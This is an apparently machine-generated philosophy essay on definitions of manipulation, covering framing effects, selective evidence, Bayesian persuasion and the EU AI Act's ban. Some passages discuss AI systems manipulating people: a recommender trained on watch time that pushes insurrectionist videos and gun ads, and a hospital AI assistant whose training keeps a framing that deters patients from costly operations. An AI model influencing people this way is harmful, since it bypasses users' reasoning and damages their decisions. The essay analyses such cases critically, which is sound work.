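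The reply is harder to defend when the hearer has no false belief. A person can be ignorant of something without being deceived about it. In his 2023 paper, Cohen cites James Edwin Mahon, who distinguishes deceiving a person from keeping her in ignorance. He also cites Thomas Carson, who thinks that withholding information can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. A customer does not deceive a shopkeeper by keeping quiet about why she wants to buy something.

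Voters probably do not clearly expect a campaign to explain how it picked its argument. Some will assume that the author thought it the best one, others will assume that campaigns test their material, and many will never think about it. On this reply, an undisclosed test could have manipulated only those who wrongly assume that the author thought the argument the best one. Even they may not have been manipulated, because Bělohrad requires the manipulator to intentionally project an intention that she does not have. He compares this to lying, and warns that we cannot simply attribute hidden motives to people and call them manipulators. By this standard, a campaign has not manipulated anyone if it says nothing about its tests and does not mean to give any impression of how it chose its argument.

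The false belief also has to make a difference. Many of Green's supporters would presumably have voted for someone else if they had known her priorities. If Jacques had known about the inheritance, he would have had a reason to check his cousin's arguments more carefully, but they would have been just as strong. The reply therefore explains our verdict on Green much better than our verdict on James, which probably depends more on the harm he intended.

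Cohen rejects Bělohrad's general claim because guilt, vanity and desire can move people who see exactly what is happening. Bělohrad asks whether a manipulator could state her intentions openly and still succeed. Cohen answers with open-label placebos, which doctors tell patients are placebos. According to the evidence he cites, they still have an effect. But none of his counterexamples is a sound argument, so it could still be true that someone who uses only sound arguments does not manipulate people unless he misleads them about what he is doing.

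### A manipulative sender and an unmanipulated hearer

One can also grant that Green and James acted manipulatively but deny that anybody was manipulated. Gorin moves quickly from the claim that the sender acted manipulatively to the claim that the hearer was manipulated. His best support for the second claim is the woman in Trust Me who reads the journal. She would think badly of the man, but she would probably also feel that he had managed her, and that her trust in him came from his efforts rather than her own judgment.

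Gorin could also point out that James acted manipulatively to get Jacques to kill himself, and that Jacques killed himself as a result. One might reasonably ask what more James would have to do to have manipulated him.

A comparison with lying suggests that a manipulative act might get the sender what he wants without leaving the hearer manipulated. Suppose the owner of a café on the road to a bridge believes that the bridge is closed, but tells a driver that it is open so that she will pass his café. In fact, the bridge reopened that morning. He lied to her, she believed him, and he got what he wanted. But he did not deceive her about the bridge, because what he told her was true.

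Bělohrad would reject this way of dividing the question, because he thinks an attempt to manipulate already meets all the conditions for manipulation. His account is therefore a theory of what senders do. The identical-message argument works against a theory of what happens to hearers only if some hearer reasons well and is still manipulated. Green's voters do not clearly fit that description, since they were mistaken about her, and neither does the woman in Trust Me. Jacques comes closer, but only if we judge his reasoning by the beliefs he already had about God and the meaning of life.

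### Philosophers' verdicts and everyone else's

These verdicts all come from philosophers considering invented examples, and other people may use the word "manipulation" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that our usage is inconsistent about whether a mental state has to be faulty by the manipulator's standards or by objective ones. Our usage may be just as inconsistent about a sound argument chosen for its effect.

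In experiments on free will, researchers have asked people whether someone who has been brainwashed or indoctrinated acts freely, and the answers seem to depend on how much people think it has impaired his mind. This is only indirect evidence for receiver-side accounts, because the researchers assumed that the person had been manipulated and did not test when people would call an influence manipulative.

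A more direct experiment would show everyone the same leaflet and vary what they learn about its history. Some participants would read that the engineer wrote it as her best argument, and others that the campaign picked it by counting votes and either told the voters so or didn't. Participants would then say separately whether the sender acted manipulatively and whether the voter was manipulated, because their answers might well differ.

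The experimenters would also need to vary the cause that the leaflet supports. People often use "manipulation" to express disapproval, so someone who hates the barrier may apply the word to any leaflet in favour of it. The most informative participants would be those who approve of the barrier and know that the campaign disclosed its test. If they still called the voter manipulated but not the engineer's reader, that would be better evidence that selection history matters than any of Gorin's or Klenk's cases.

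## Bypassed reasoning that nobody selected, and accounts that require both

An experiment on how people use the word "manipulation" could also reverse the leaflet cases. Participants would read about a message that made its hearers reason badly, although nobody had chosen it for that effect. If they said the hearers had been manipulated, this would suggest that causing bad reasoning is enough for manipulation, however the message was chosen.

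### A panic and the man who uses it

Suppose Walter, who nearly drowned in the last flood, speaks at a public meeting about the flood barrier. He is certain that another flood is coming this winter. The evidence doesn't support this, but he is terrified and wants to warn his neighbours. His fear spreads to the audience. People who came with questions about the cost go home without asking them, and several later vote for the barrier because they are too frightened to think about anything else.

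Walter did not act manipulatively. On both Klenk's indifference account and Noggle's 1996 account, sincere alarmists like him are not acting manipulatively. His neighbours reasoned about as badly as the citizens in Gorin's case Legislation, whom officials frightened before introducing a security bill. But it would be odd for a neighbour who knew that Walter had meant every word to say the next morning that she had been manipulated. She would more naturally say that she had got carried away.

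A campaign organizer in the hall notices that frightened people don't ask about the cost, so he books Walter to speak across the rest of town. Walter suspects nothing and gives the same speech just as sincerely. The second audience panics exactly as the first did, but its members do have a complaint about manipulation, against the organizer, because he put Walter in front of them to stop them thinking. Walter's motive and his hearers' reaction are the same at both meetings, so the difference can't lie in the speaker or in what happens in his hearers' minds.

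The story could also spread without the organizer. Some people who repeat it add a drowned child they believe they heard about. That version frightens people more, so they repeat it more often, and after a week it is the only one in circulation. Nobody chose this version for its effect, but the town is hearing it partly because it frightens people out of checking it. Whether the last people to hear it were manipulated depends on whether such a process can take the organizer's place.

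### One figure has to come first

A doctor tells a patient that ten percent of people die from an operation and ninety percent survive. She has never thought about the order. The patient focuses on the deaths, barely takes in the rest and refuses, though he would have accepted if she had started with the survivors. She clearly didn't manipulate him. It also sounds wrong to say that he was manipulated, although the order of two figures should not have determined his choice.

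Some defenders of nudges draw a broader conclusion from cases like this. They argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a doctor who can't avoid pushing her patient in some direction does not manipulate him by deliberately choosing which one.

The encyclopedia answers with the example of a man on a subway train who could not avoid bumping into somebody but did not have to bump his rival out of the door. Similarly, the doctor had to use some order, but a colleague who starts with the deaths because he wants the bed for someone else could easily have avoided choosing the order for that reason.

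This reply is stronger here than it was against the flood-barrier campaign, because the colleague's patient loses the chance to decide based on the odds. The argument that framing is unavoidable therefore excuses the first doctor, who didn't choose the order for its effect. It does little to excuse nudges, which are by definition deliberate attempts to get people to choose better.

Once the first doctor has read the research on framing, she can no longer say that she hasn't thought about it. If she tosses a coin before each consultation, she no longer chooses the order of the figures, but the order still pushes patients toward one option. If she also asks patients to repeat both figures in their own words, she may reduce that push. She could instead use whichever order leaves the most patients able to state both figures correctly. She would then be choosing the order for its effect, but that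 effect would be to help patients understand their odds. A cafeteria manager has fewer options of this kind, because the arrangement of food on a shelf gives customers little to understand.

She might also keep her old habit. Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate by aiming to get someone to do what she wants while being reckless about how she does it. By that standard, the doctor is not manipulating anyone as long as she has no preference about what the patient decides. If she hopes he will refuse and is happy to let her habit steer him that way, it is much harder to clear her of manipulation.

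### Adding an explanation

Daniel, who feels a craving when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, is the clearest of these cases because the stranger sends no message. The example appears in a Cardiff University post about *Manipulative Machines*, a 2022 paper by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson. They want an account of manipulation that does not require intention, and Daniel's case shows why dropping that requirement is not enough.

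They want such an account because of cases like this one. An engineer at Instagram builds a program to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows users in the United States extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this and expected the program to find things people were already interested in. At least the second group seems to have been manipulated, even though nobody intended to manipulate them.

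Pepp and colleagues' account has two conditions. A feature or a piece of behaviour counts as manipulation only if:

1. it tends to influence what others do in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
2. this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

They add the second condition to separate the program from the stranger. The program recommends these videos partly because doing so gets people to watch more of them than they would rationally have chosen to. Daniel's likely reaction to the stranger's face does not explain why she has that face. But suppose a bar owner knows Daniel's history and pays the stranger to sit by the window. His reaction still doesn't explain her face, but she is now in the window because the sight of her gets him through the door.

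Intention and training are two ways of meeting the second condition. Dr. Rasmussin intended to put Ms. Jackson off a futile treatment, and gave her only the death rate because such words put people off. The condition is close to the idea of an etiological function, but "part of the explanation" is looser than most definitions of a function and does not require that one thing be copied from another.

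The condition also gives sensible results for Walter. His voice shakes at the first meeting because he is afraid, but at the second he is on the platform because his voice stops people from thinking. The version of the rumour with the drowned child also meets both conditions, so it would count as manipulation even though everyone who tells it believes it. Some readers will think this stretches the word, but anyone who accepts the verdict on Instagram's program needs a reason to reject it here, since the engineer was as innocent as the people who repeat the rumour.

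A crying baby is a harder case. If natural selection preserved the sound because adults find it very difficult to ignore, and if their response bypasses deliberation, then babies manipulate their parents. Biologists who use "manipulation" for animal signals would accept this result, but in ordinary speech we would probably say it only as a joke. Dressing to attract people raises a similar problem. A man may wear a jacket because it makes others like him before they have thought about it, yet it seems harsh to call the jacket manipulative. Much depends on how strictly we read "bypass", which remains difficult to define.

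The program also measured viewing time, not bypassing, and people may have good reason to watch a video for hours. To tell whether the second condition is met, we therefore need to know why people kept watching the winning videos. A viewer who sympathizes with the videos might still choose to watch them all after reflecting, while one who finds them disgusting but engrossing probably would not. The same recommendation may therefore bypass one viewer's reasoning but not the other's. Because the account concerns what a recommendation tends to do, a recommendation can be manipulative even when a particular viewer, such as a researcher who studies extremism, watches for good reasons and is not manipulated.

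The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *Manipulative Machines* for the view that manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent, and that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense. The Cardiff University post, by contrast, identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator and denies that talk of manipulative algorithms is metaphorical or imprecise. It also asks the companies to take precautions before they release such systems, so calling the algorithm the manipulator need not excuse the people who built it.

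### Behaviour explained by an injustice

Pepp and colleagues ask what makes an influence manipulative. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) asks instead what it is to be manipulated, a question his indifference account had left open. He answers that a piece of behaviour is manipulated if, only if and because an injustice explains it in the right way. He defines an injustice as the violation of a right or entitlement, and he counts beliefs and desires as behaviour.

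He tests this on *Othello*. Suppose Iago had been honest, and Othello had come to suspect his wife because of a bad dream or the onset of madness. His behaviour would have been tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. Suppose instead that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago had led him to it. Klenk concludes that a manipulated belief need not be faulty, and that whether a belief is manipulated depends on how it came about.

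On this account, neither Daniel nor Walter's first audience was manipulated, because nobody wronged them. The doctor's patient was not manipulated either, because the doctor gave him both figures. The patient whose nurse read him only a death rate from a form may have been manipulated. If hospitals owe patients a balanced account of the odds, whoever drew up the form wronged him, so he was manipulated even though the nurse did nothing manipulative.

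The words "in the right way" have to exclude some injustices. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it except a piano. She plays it to pass the time and develops a passion for it. The injustice helped to cause her passion, but she has not been manipulated into it. Klenk's reason is that the passion would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice.

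This test is difficult to apply to messages. The flood-barrier campaign's voter would have voted the same way if the engineer had sent her the identical leaflet, so perhaps any wrong the campaign did her does not explain her vote. In that case, the campaign acted manipulatively but the voter was not manipulated. But Ms. Jackson would also have given up her treatment if an innocent nurse had read her the same figure, and she is supposed to be a clear case of someone who was manipulated. If the test allows us to replace the sender with an innocent one, it implies that neither woman was manipulated. Otherwise, we need another reason to say that the voter was not. Klenk says that a thorough assessment would need a longer discussion of when an explanation is relevant than he can offer.

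The account does explain some cases that have no individual manipulator. Klenk discusses Vasanti, a woman in India whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes. After years in an abusive marriage, Vasanti regarded the abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Her preferences may be consistent, and she may endorse them on reflection, so it is hard to say what is wrong with them by looking only at her mind. Enoch's explanation is that injustice produced them, and Klenk thinks this makes them manipulated. It seems at least as natural to call Vasanti oppressed, but her case shows why someone might judge a state of mind by its history even when nobody designed that history.

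Klenk also considers underpasses built so low that they kept certain classes of people from reaching the beach. He says the city's architecture manipulates these people. Yet they may know exactly why they can't get there, and their reasoning may be excellent. Similarly, an injustice explains why a man hands his wallet to a mugger, but we would normally call that coercion. The account seems to need a further condition on the victim's mind, such as a mistake or an impairment, to separate manipulation from other ways of suffering an injustice.

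It may exclude too much as well. In chess, a player can make moves on one side of the board to draw the opponent's defences away from the other. Klenk says the opponent has perhaps been fooled or duped but not manipulated, since the rules allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trickery in games as manipulation that is not wrong at all. Klenk treats flirting and helpful nudges differently, saying that if they result in manipulated behaviour, they involve some injustice, however minor. But if we can look for a minor injustice after deciding that someone was manipulated, we will nearly always find one.

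### Either/or accounts and clusters

If neither bad reasoning nor the message's history is enough for every case, we could call an influence manipulation if a person or process selected it for its effect or if it makes someone reason badly. This would count Daniel and Walter's first audience as manipulated. It would also count the tested smoke alarm as manipulative. The either/or accounts in the literature are more cautious.

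Joel Rudinow gave an early account in 1978. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, his final version says that A attempts to manipulate S if and only if A attempts to influence S's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Both alternatives require an attempt, so the doctor and the stranger are not manipulators under this definition. Rudinow's account also requires something of both sides, except that the manipulator need only suppose that his victim has a weakness.

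Rudinow also gives an example that is a problem for any account on which manipulation requires bad reasoning. A malingerer who wants a hospital bed pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks a psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the pretence, but the hospital's rules oblige her to agree. The malingerer seems to have manipulated them both, although the psychiatrist has no false belief and does what her position requires. Saying that he manipulated her situation rather than her mind would make "manipulation" cover two rather different things, and we would still want to know why we use one word for both.

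Klenk makes this complaint against either/or accounts. He says a list of sufficient conditions doesn't tell us which conditions belong on it or what is necessary for manipulation, and that a simpler theory is more likely to be true. He also mentions an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock. Participants read short descriptions of standard cases, including Othello's. They agreed these were cases of manipulation, but disagreed about whether this was because the victims were deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk thinks people are unlikely to be so badly mistaken about manipulation, since evolution has made us fairly good at recognizing cheats. He suggests they are all responding to an injustice.

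The experiment gives this suggestion little support. Injustice was not among the four answers, and by Klenk's description all the relevant cases plausibly involved an injustice. An either/or theorist can explain the results more directly, because on that view different participants were right about different conditions. Klenk accepts that this would explain the disagreement but rejects it on grounds of simplicity. But simplicity counts for less if the simpler theory implies that the people at the underpass were manipulated.

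Another response is to stop looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and the inhibition of rational deliberation, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen's 2025 book develops this into a cluster concept, one that applies to things according to how closely they resemble the standard cases. In Cohen's view, there is no point at which manipulation begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that make an influence more like operating a mechanism include an intention to influence someone in that way. Other features, such as exploiting the hearer's vulnerabilities, can involve damage to her reasoning.

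This approach makes sense of our hesitation about the cases. Rasmussin has most of the features. The doctor who gives both figures has hardly any, though her patient may not notice the influence of the order. Something gets into Daniel's head and acts on a vulnerability, with an effect he doesn't want, so merely counting features might suggest that he has been manipulated to some extent. Cohen can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that nobody is operating him. But then the verdict depends mainly on the comparison with a mechanism, which seems to need an operator or something that functions like one.

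A cluster of features also does little to settle disagreements about borderline cases, because each side can stress a different feature. Barnhill recommends that applied ethicists identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, but thinks lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition that identifies the forms they ought to regulate.

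### Objective or effect in European law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a rule of roughly this kind. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

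The ban therefore draws on both views of manipulation. Its condition on the hearer is close to what Gorin calls subverting the hearer's rational capacities. The ban does not apply if a program picks a leaflet by counting pledges but the leaflet gives a clear and sound argument and impairs nobody's ability to decide.

The ban's requirements for the sender are less clear. The effect of distorting behaviour is enough, even if nobody intended it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the prohibition applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. But the word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose behind the technique itself, at least when the technique is manipulative. A system could have this effect through an accident of wording, and it would be strange to call that accident purposeful.

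The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may deploy manipulative and deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, its provider should take proportionate measures against this before putting it on the market. More generally, providers should guard against prohibited behaviour as far as it is reasonably foreseeable. This duty would make little sense if the ban covered only systems whose makers meant them to manipulate people. The duty is close to what Pepp and colleagues ask of companies.

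The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and courts could give "purposefully" more weight. The European Commission itself says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, because a breach can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant gives the death rate before the survival rate, and its makers never considered the order. If patients refuse operations they need, the assistant may have had a harmful effect on their decisions, but the order hardly looks like a purposefully manipulative technique. But if training kept that order because it led fewer patients to ask for an expensive operation, the case for applying the ban is much stronger, even if nobody at the company noticed. A court would have to decide whether a purpose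 can come from training. Pepp and colleagues' second condition would be one way to argue that it can.

The law also leaves out much that we would ordinarily call manipulation, because the harm has to be significant. Under Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law, common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) worries about conversations with therapeutic chatbots that each seem insignificant but deepen a person's distress over months. He accepts that the law covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. It would be difficult to identify a particular message that appreciably impaired the person's decision.

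### Verdicts on the main cases

In the table, "the tested leaflet" means the flood-barrier campaign's original leaflet, which has a sound argument that the voter follows correctly and no note about the test. The entries for Klenk's injustice account show whether the hearer was manipulated, and the other entries show whether the influence was manipulation.

| Account | Dr. Rasmussin's wording | Walter's first speech | The doctor's accidental order | Daniel | The tested leaflet | Instagram's program |
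|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection for effect is enough | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanna and Renzo: intention and worse reasoning | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pepp and colleagues: bypassing that explains the influence | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Klenk: an injustice explains the behaviour | Yes, if the piano test allows it | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if it wrongs the viewers |
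| Cohen: resemblance to standard cases | Strongly | Hardly | Hardly | No | Slightly | To some extent |

Accounts that require both intention and worse reasoning handle Walter, the doctor and Daniel easily. But the intention condition excludes Instagram's program, and it may also exclude some people who manipulate others. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly why she gives them, although she has no conscious intention of making anyone feel guilty. Small children and habitual manipulators raise the same problem. A defender can say that these people's intentions are unconscious, but can't say this of the program.

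Pepp and colleagues can count Joan's case as manipulation if the guilt bypasses her relatives' reasoning and helps to explain the presents. But their explanatory condition also has a drawback, because it can treat the first person an influence reaches differently from the next, even when both react the same way. Suppose the program shows one of the videos for the first time by pure chance, and a viewer watches it all evening against her better judgment. Because it worked on her, the program shows it to a second viewer, who reacts the same way. The program made only the second recommendation because of the video's effect, so on their account only the second is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues can treat the two viewers alike, but only because they call their lucky, untrained recommender manipulative.

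The condition that reasoning must go wrong is a drawback for all these accounts, because it excludes Rudinow's psychiatrist. It also excludes Gorin's and Klenk's cases of sound arguments chosen because they work, unless the hearer is mistaken about the sender or has reasoned badly in a way that isn't evident from the argument itself.

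## How choosing the evidence can spoil the hearer's reasoning

A hearer can reason badly without making a mistake that anyone could find by reading her argument. Suppose a company has run ten studies of a new drug, and its representative shows three of them to Ruth, who buys medicines for a hospital. All three are genuine, competent and positive. How strongly they support the drug depends on how he picked them.

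### Three positive studies out of ten

Say that each study comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't, independently of the others. Before the meeting, Ruth thinks the drug is as likely to work as not. Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind:

odds after = odds before × P(message | drug works) / P(message | drug does not work)

If the representative drew the three studies at random, the probability that all three are positive is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the drug works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it doesn't. Even odds that the drug works therefore rise to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93.

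But suppose he looks through the results first. If at least three are positive, he shows her three of those, and otherwise he cancels the meeting. Ten studies of a working drug almost always include at least three positive ones. Ten studies of a useless drug do so about 62 percent of the time, since they produce three false positives on average. She is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to be shown three positive studies if the drug works as if it doesn't.

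| How he chose the three studies | Chance of this message if the drug works | Chance if it does not | Probability that it works, given the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| Three positives, if ten studies contain them | 0.998 | 0.617 | 0.62 |
| Three positives, if twenty studies contain them | More than 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.51 |

Ruth doesn't know his rule, so she takes the studies for a random sample and correctly calculates a 0.93 probability that the drug works. If he visits her about many drugs, half of which work, she will be 93 percent sure of every drug he presents, but 38 percent of those will be useless. The seven studies he left in his bag may even all be negative, in which case anyone who saw all ten would put the probability that the drug works at about 0.03.

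### What the speaker would otherwise have said

*Updating Probabilities* (2014) discusses this kind of error in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows her a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If he makes that choice by tossing a coin, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so the probability that it is behind door 2 is 2/3. A contestant who just rules out door 3 and gives the other two doors an even chance ignores how the host chose which door to open.

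Suppose instead that a gust of wind had blown door 3 open, and was just as likely to have opened door 2. An even chance would then have been correct. The contestant sees the same goat in both cases but should draw different conclusions. To get the right answer, she has to consider what *Updating Probabilities* calls the host's protocol, which is what he would have said in every circumstance.

Taking a message at face value is safe under a condition that statisticians call "coarsening at random". Roughly, the speaker must be equally likely to give the message in every situation where it is true. The wind meets this condition, but the host and the representative don't. The representative was more likely to pick these three studies if few of the others were positive.

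A speaker can break the condition without wanting to persuade anybody. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. A friend rolls it and tells you, truthfully, either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If the result is 3 or 4, she tosses a coin to decide which to say. Suppose she says "between 1 and 4". Taken at face value, her statement makes the probability of a 3 equal to 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because if she had rolled a 3, she would have said this only half the time.

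No other way of handling the 3s and 4s would make both messages safe to take at face value. Each message would be safe only if she gave it every time she rolled a 3, as she does with the first message when she rolls a 1, and she can't give both.

### Did Ruth reason well?

Reasoning is good by an internal standard if the person made good use of the information she had, and by an external standard if her way of forming beliefs reliably leads to the truth in her situation. Ruth reasoned well by the internal standard if she had no reason to doubt that the studies were a fair sample. She still reasoned badly by the external standard, because treating this man's studies as a random sample will often mislead her.

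The internal standard is more demanding than it may seem, because Ruth also knows that she is talking to a salesman. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he drew the studies at random and that he picked out positive ones. She should then end up at 0.68, which is closer to 0.62 than to 0.93. A random draw seldom produces three positives, so seeing three makes it about 81 percent likely that he picked them. Even if she had initially thought there was only a one in ten chance that he picked them, she should have stopped at 0.83.

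Suppose Ruth's colleague has no reason for suspicion either, and receives the same three studies from somebody who did draw them at random. Both women reason the same way, but only the colleague's method is reliable with her source. A receiver-side account with an external standard can therefore distinguish the two cases, which answers the identical-message argument in cases like this. As with the stopped clock, the account is then no longer purely receiver-side. That seems a small drawback, because Ruth reads studies to find out which drugs work, and whether her way of reading them achieves this depends partly on where the studies come from.

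The sender's motives still don't affect how reliable the hearer's reasoning is. If the representative's new assistant had packed only the positive studies because he thought the others were failed experiments, Ruth's reasoning would have been just as unreliable, but we would hardly say that he manipulated her. So an account with an external standard still needs a condition on the sender, as it did for the nurse who read out a death rate from a form.

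It also has to specify which setting counts. Ruth's habit of trusting studies may serve her well with most companies and badly with this one. If we are asking whether this representative manipulated her, it seems natural to consider how the habit works with him. But someone assessing how good Ruth is at her job might reasonably look at all the companies she deals with.

### A judge who knows how the prosecutor chose

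In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a sender can gain from persuading someone who knows exactly what the sender is doing and draws only correct conclusions. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

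We can work out his best design. He has nothing to gain from a result that clears a guilty person, so the investigation should incriminate every guilty defendant. He would also like it to incriminate innocent ones as often as possible, say with probability x. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge will convict as long as this is at least 0.5, so 0.7x can be no more than 0.3, and the largest x the prosecutor can use is 3/7. The investigation then incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to only 30 convictions.

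No design could get him a higher conviction rate. If the judge updates correctly, her probabilities after the various possible results must average 0.3, the probability she started with. She never convicts below 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent of the time. If she required a probability of 0.9, she could convict at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of the time.

The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right about 70 by acquitting everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor has obtained 60 convictions without making the judge's verdicts any more accurate.

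Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender like the prosecutor as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action", but on a receiver-side account he has not manipulated the judge. She correctly believes that half the people she convicts are guilty, and her reasoning meets both the internal and the external standard. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation either, because the prosecutor hid nothing. Klenk probably would, because the prosecutor's wish for convictions explains the design of his investigation better than any aim to reveal reasons does.

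It is certainly a bad way to run a court, but there are other reasons for that: the judge convicts people who are as likely as not to be innocent, and the prosecutor failed in his duty to carry out a better investigation. If a company designed a free trial of a kitchen gadget in the same way and explained the design on the box, there would be much less to object to. The prosecutor controls how much the judge can learn without affecting how she reasons about it.

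A buyer who knew the drug representative's rule would be in the judge's position. A visit would raise her probability that the drug works from 0.5 to 0.62, and a cancelled meeting would lower it to about 0.004, because he almost always has three positive studies of a drug that works. He visits about 81 percent of the time, so her probability would still average 0.5. Ruth's probability rises to 0.93 when he visits and presumably stays at 0.5 when he cancels, since she thinks he is only busy. Her average is about 0.84. Averaged over working and useless drugs, he can count on making her more confident than she ought to be, which the prosecutor cannot do to the judge.

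### Evidence left out for the hearer's own good

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) defines "rational manipulation" partly by what the hearer knows about how the evidence was chosen. The persuader believes her conclusion and gives good reasons for it, but she deliberately suppresses something true that the hearer would have found relevant, and the hearer has no compelling reason to expect this. In Breakey's example, Anna favours a strongly pro-choice position and is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she leaves the facts out so that they will not mislead him.

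The last condition excludes many cases. Courts tell jurors that the rules keep some kinds of evidence from them. People expect salesmen and politicians to present one side, so their audiences can look elsewhere for the other. A speaker who is short of time may also give only the points she considers strongest. By these standards, the flood-barrier campaign could probably leave out the case against the barrier without rationally manipulating anyone, as long as voters could see that they were reading a campaign leaflet.

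Anna's case is difficult for the external standard. If she is a good judge of which facts are misleading, Bob may reach the truth more reliably by listening to her than by looking at everything. By that standard, nothing is wrong with his reasoning, yet Breakey still thinks she has wronged him, because he did not consent to her strategy and she did not respect his ability to judge the facts for himself. A receiver-side theorist could accept that this is wrong without calling it manipulation, or could say that Bob did not get to use his capacity to assess evidence. The second reply seems better, but it depends on more than whether Bob's beliefs are likely to be true.

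### Propaganda made of genuine studies

Breakey's persuader believes her own conclusion, but the American tobacco industry promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking although its own studies had already linked smoking to health risks. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to study how much harm somebody could do by passing on other people's genuine results.

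The scientists in the model have two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, those who favour B try it on a number of patients. They share the results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubtful about B and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results but shows the policy makers only those in which B did worse than A.

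In many of the simulations, the scientists came to agree that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody had invented or altered a result. If B succeeds 55 percent of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26 percent of studies will show B succeeding in fewer than half the patients. Twenty scientists who all try B will therefore give the propagandist about five misleading results a round. With 100 patients per study, the proportion of misleading results falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below one in a thousand.

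The simulation results fit this arithmetic. Policy makers did better when the studies were larger, when the treatments differed more, and when they heard directly from more scientists. But adding scientists often left policy makers worse off if each still listened to the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more to choose from. Ruth has the same problem when the company runs twenty studies instead of ten.

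Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own studies and publish only the ones he liked. His best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. If he had 1,000 patients and treatment B worked 55 percent of the time, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures, so that B would appear never to work.

The model uses idealized agents and shows how selective sharing could mislead people, but it doesn't measure how far this happened in the case of tobacco. In the model, policy makers could receive the same result twice, from a scientist and from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double-counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern remained.

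Weatherall and colleagues say that the policy makers "rationally update" on all the evidence available to them. That is true by the internal standard at most. The policy makers never consider that someone may have filtered the results, although the researchers suggest that real policy makers might learn to. The researchers also say that people can expect reliable beliefs on difficult questions only from a maximal and unbiased sample of the research, which is a claim about the external standard.

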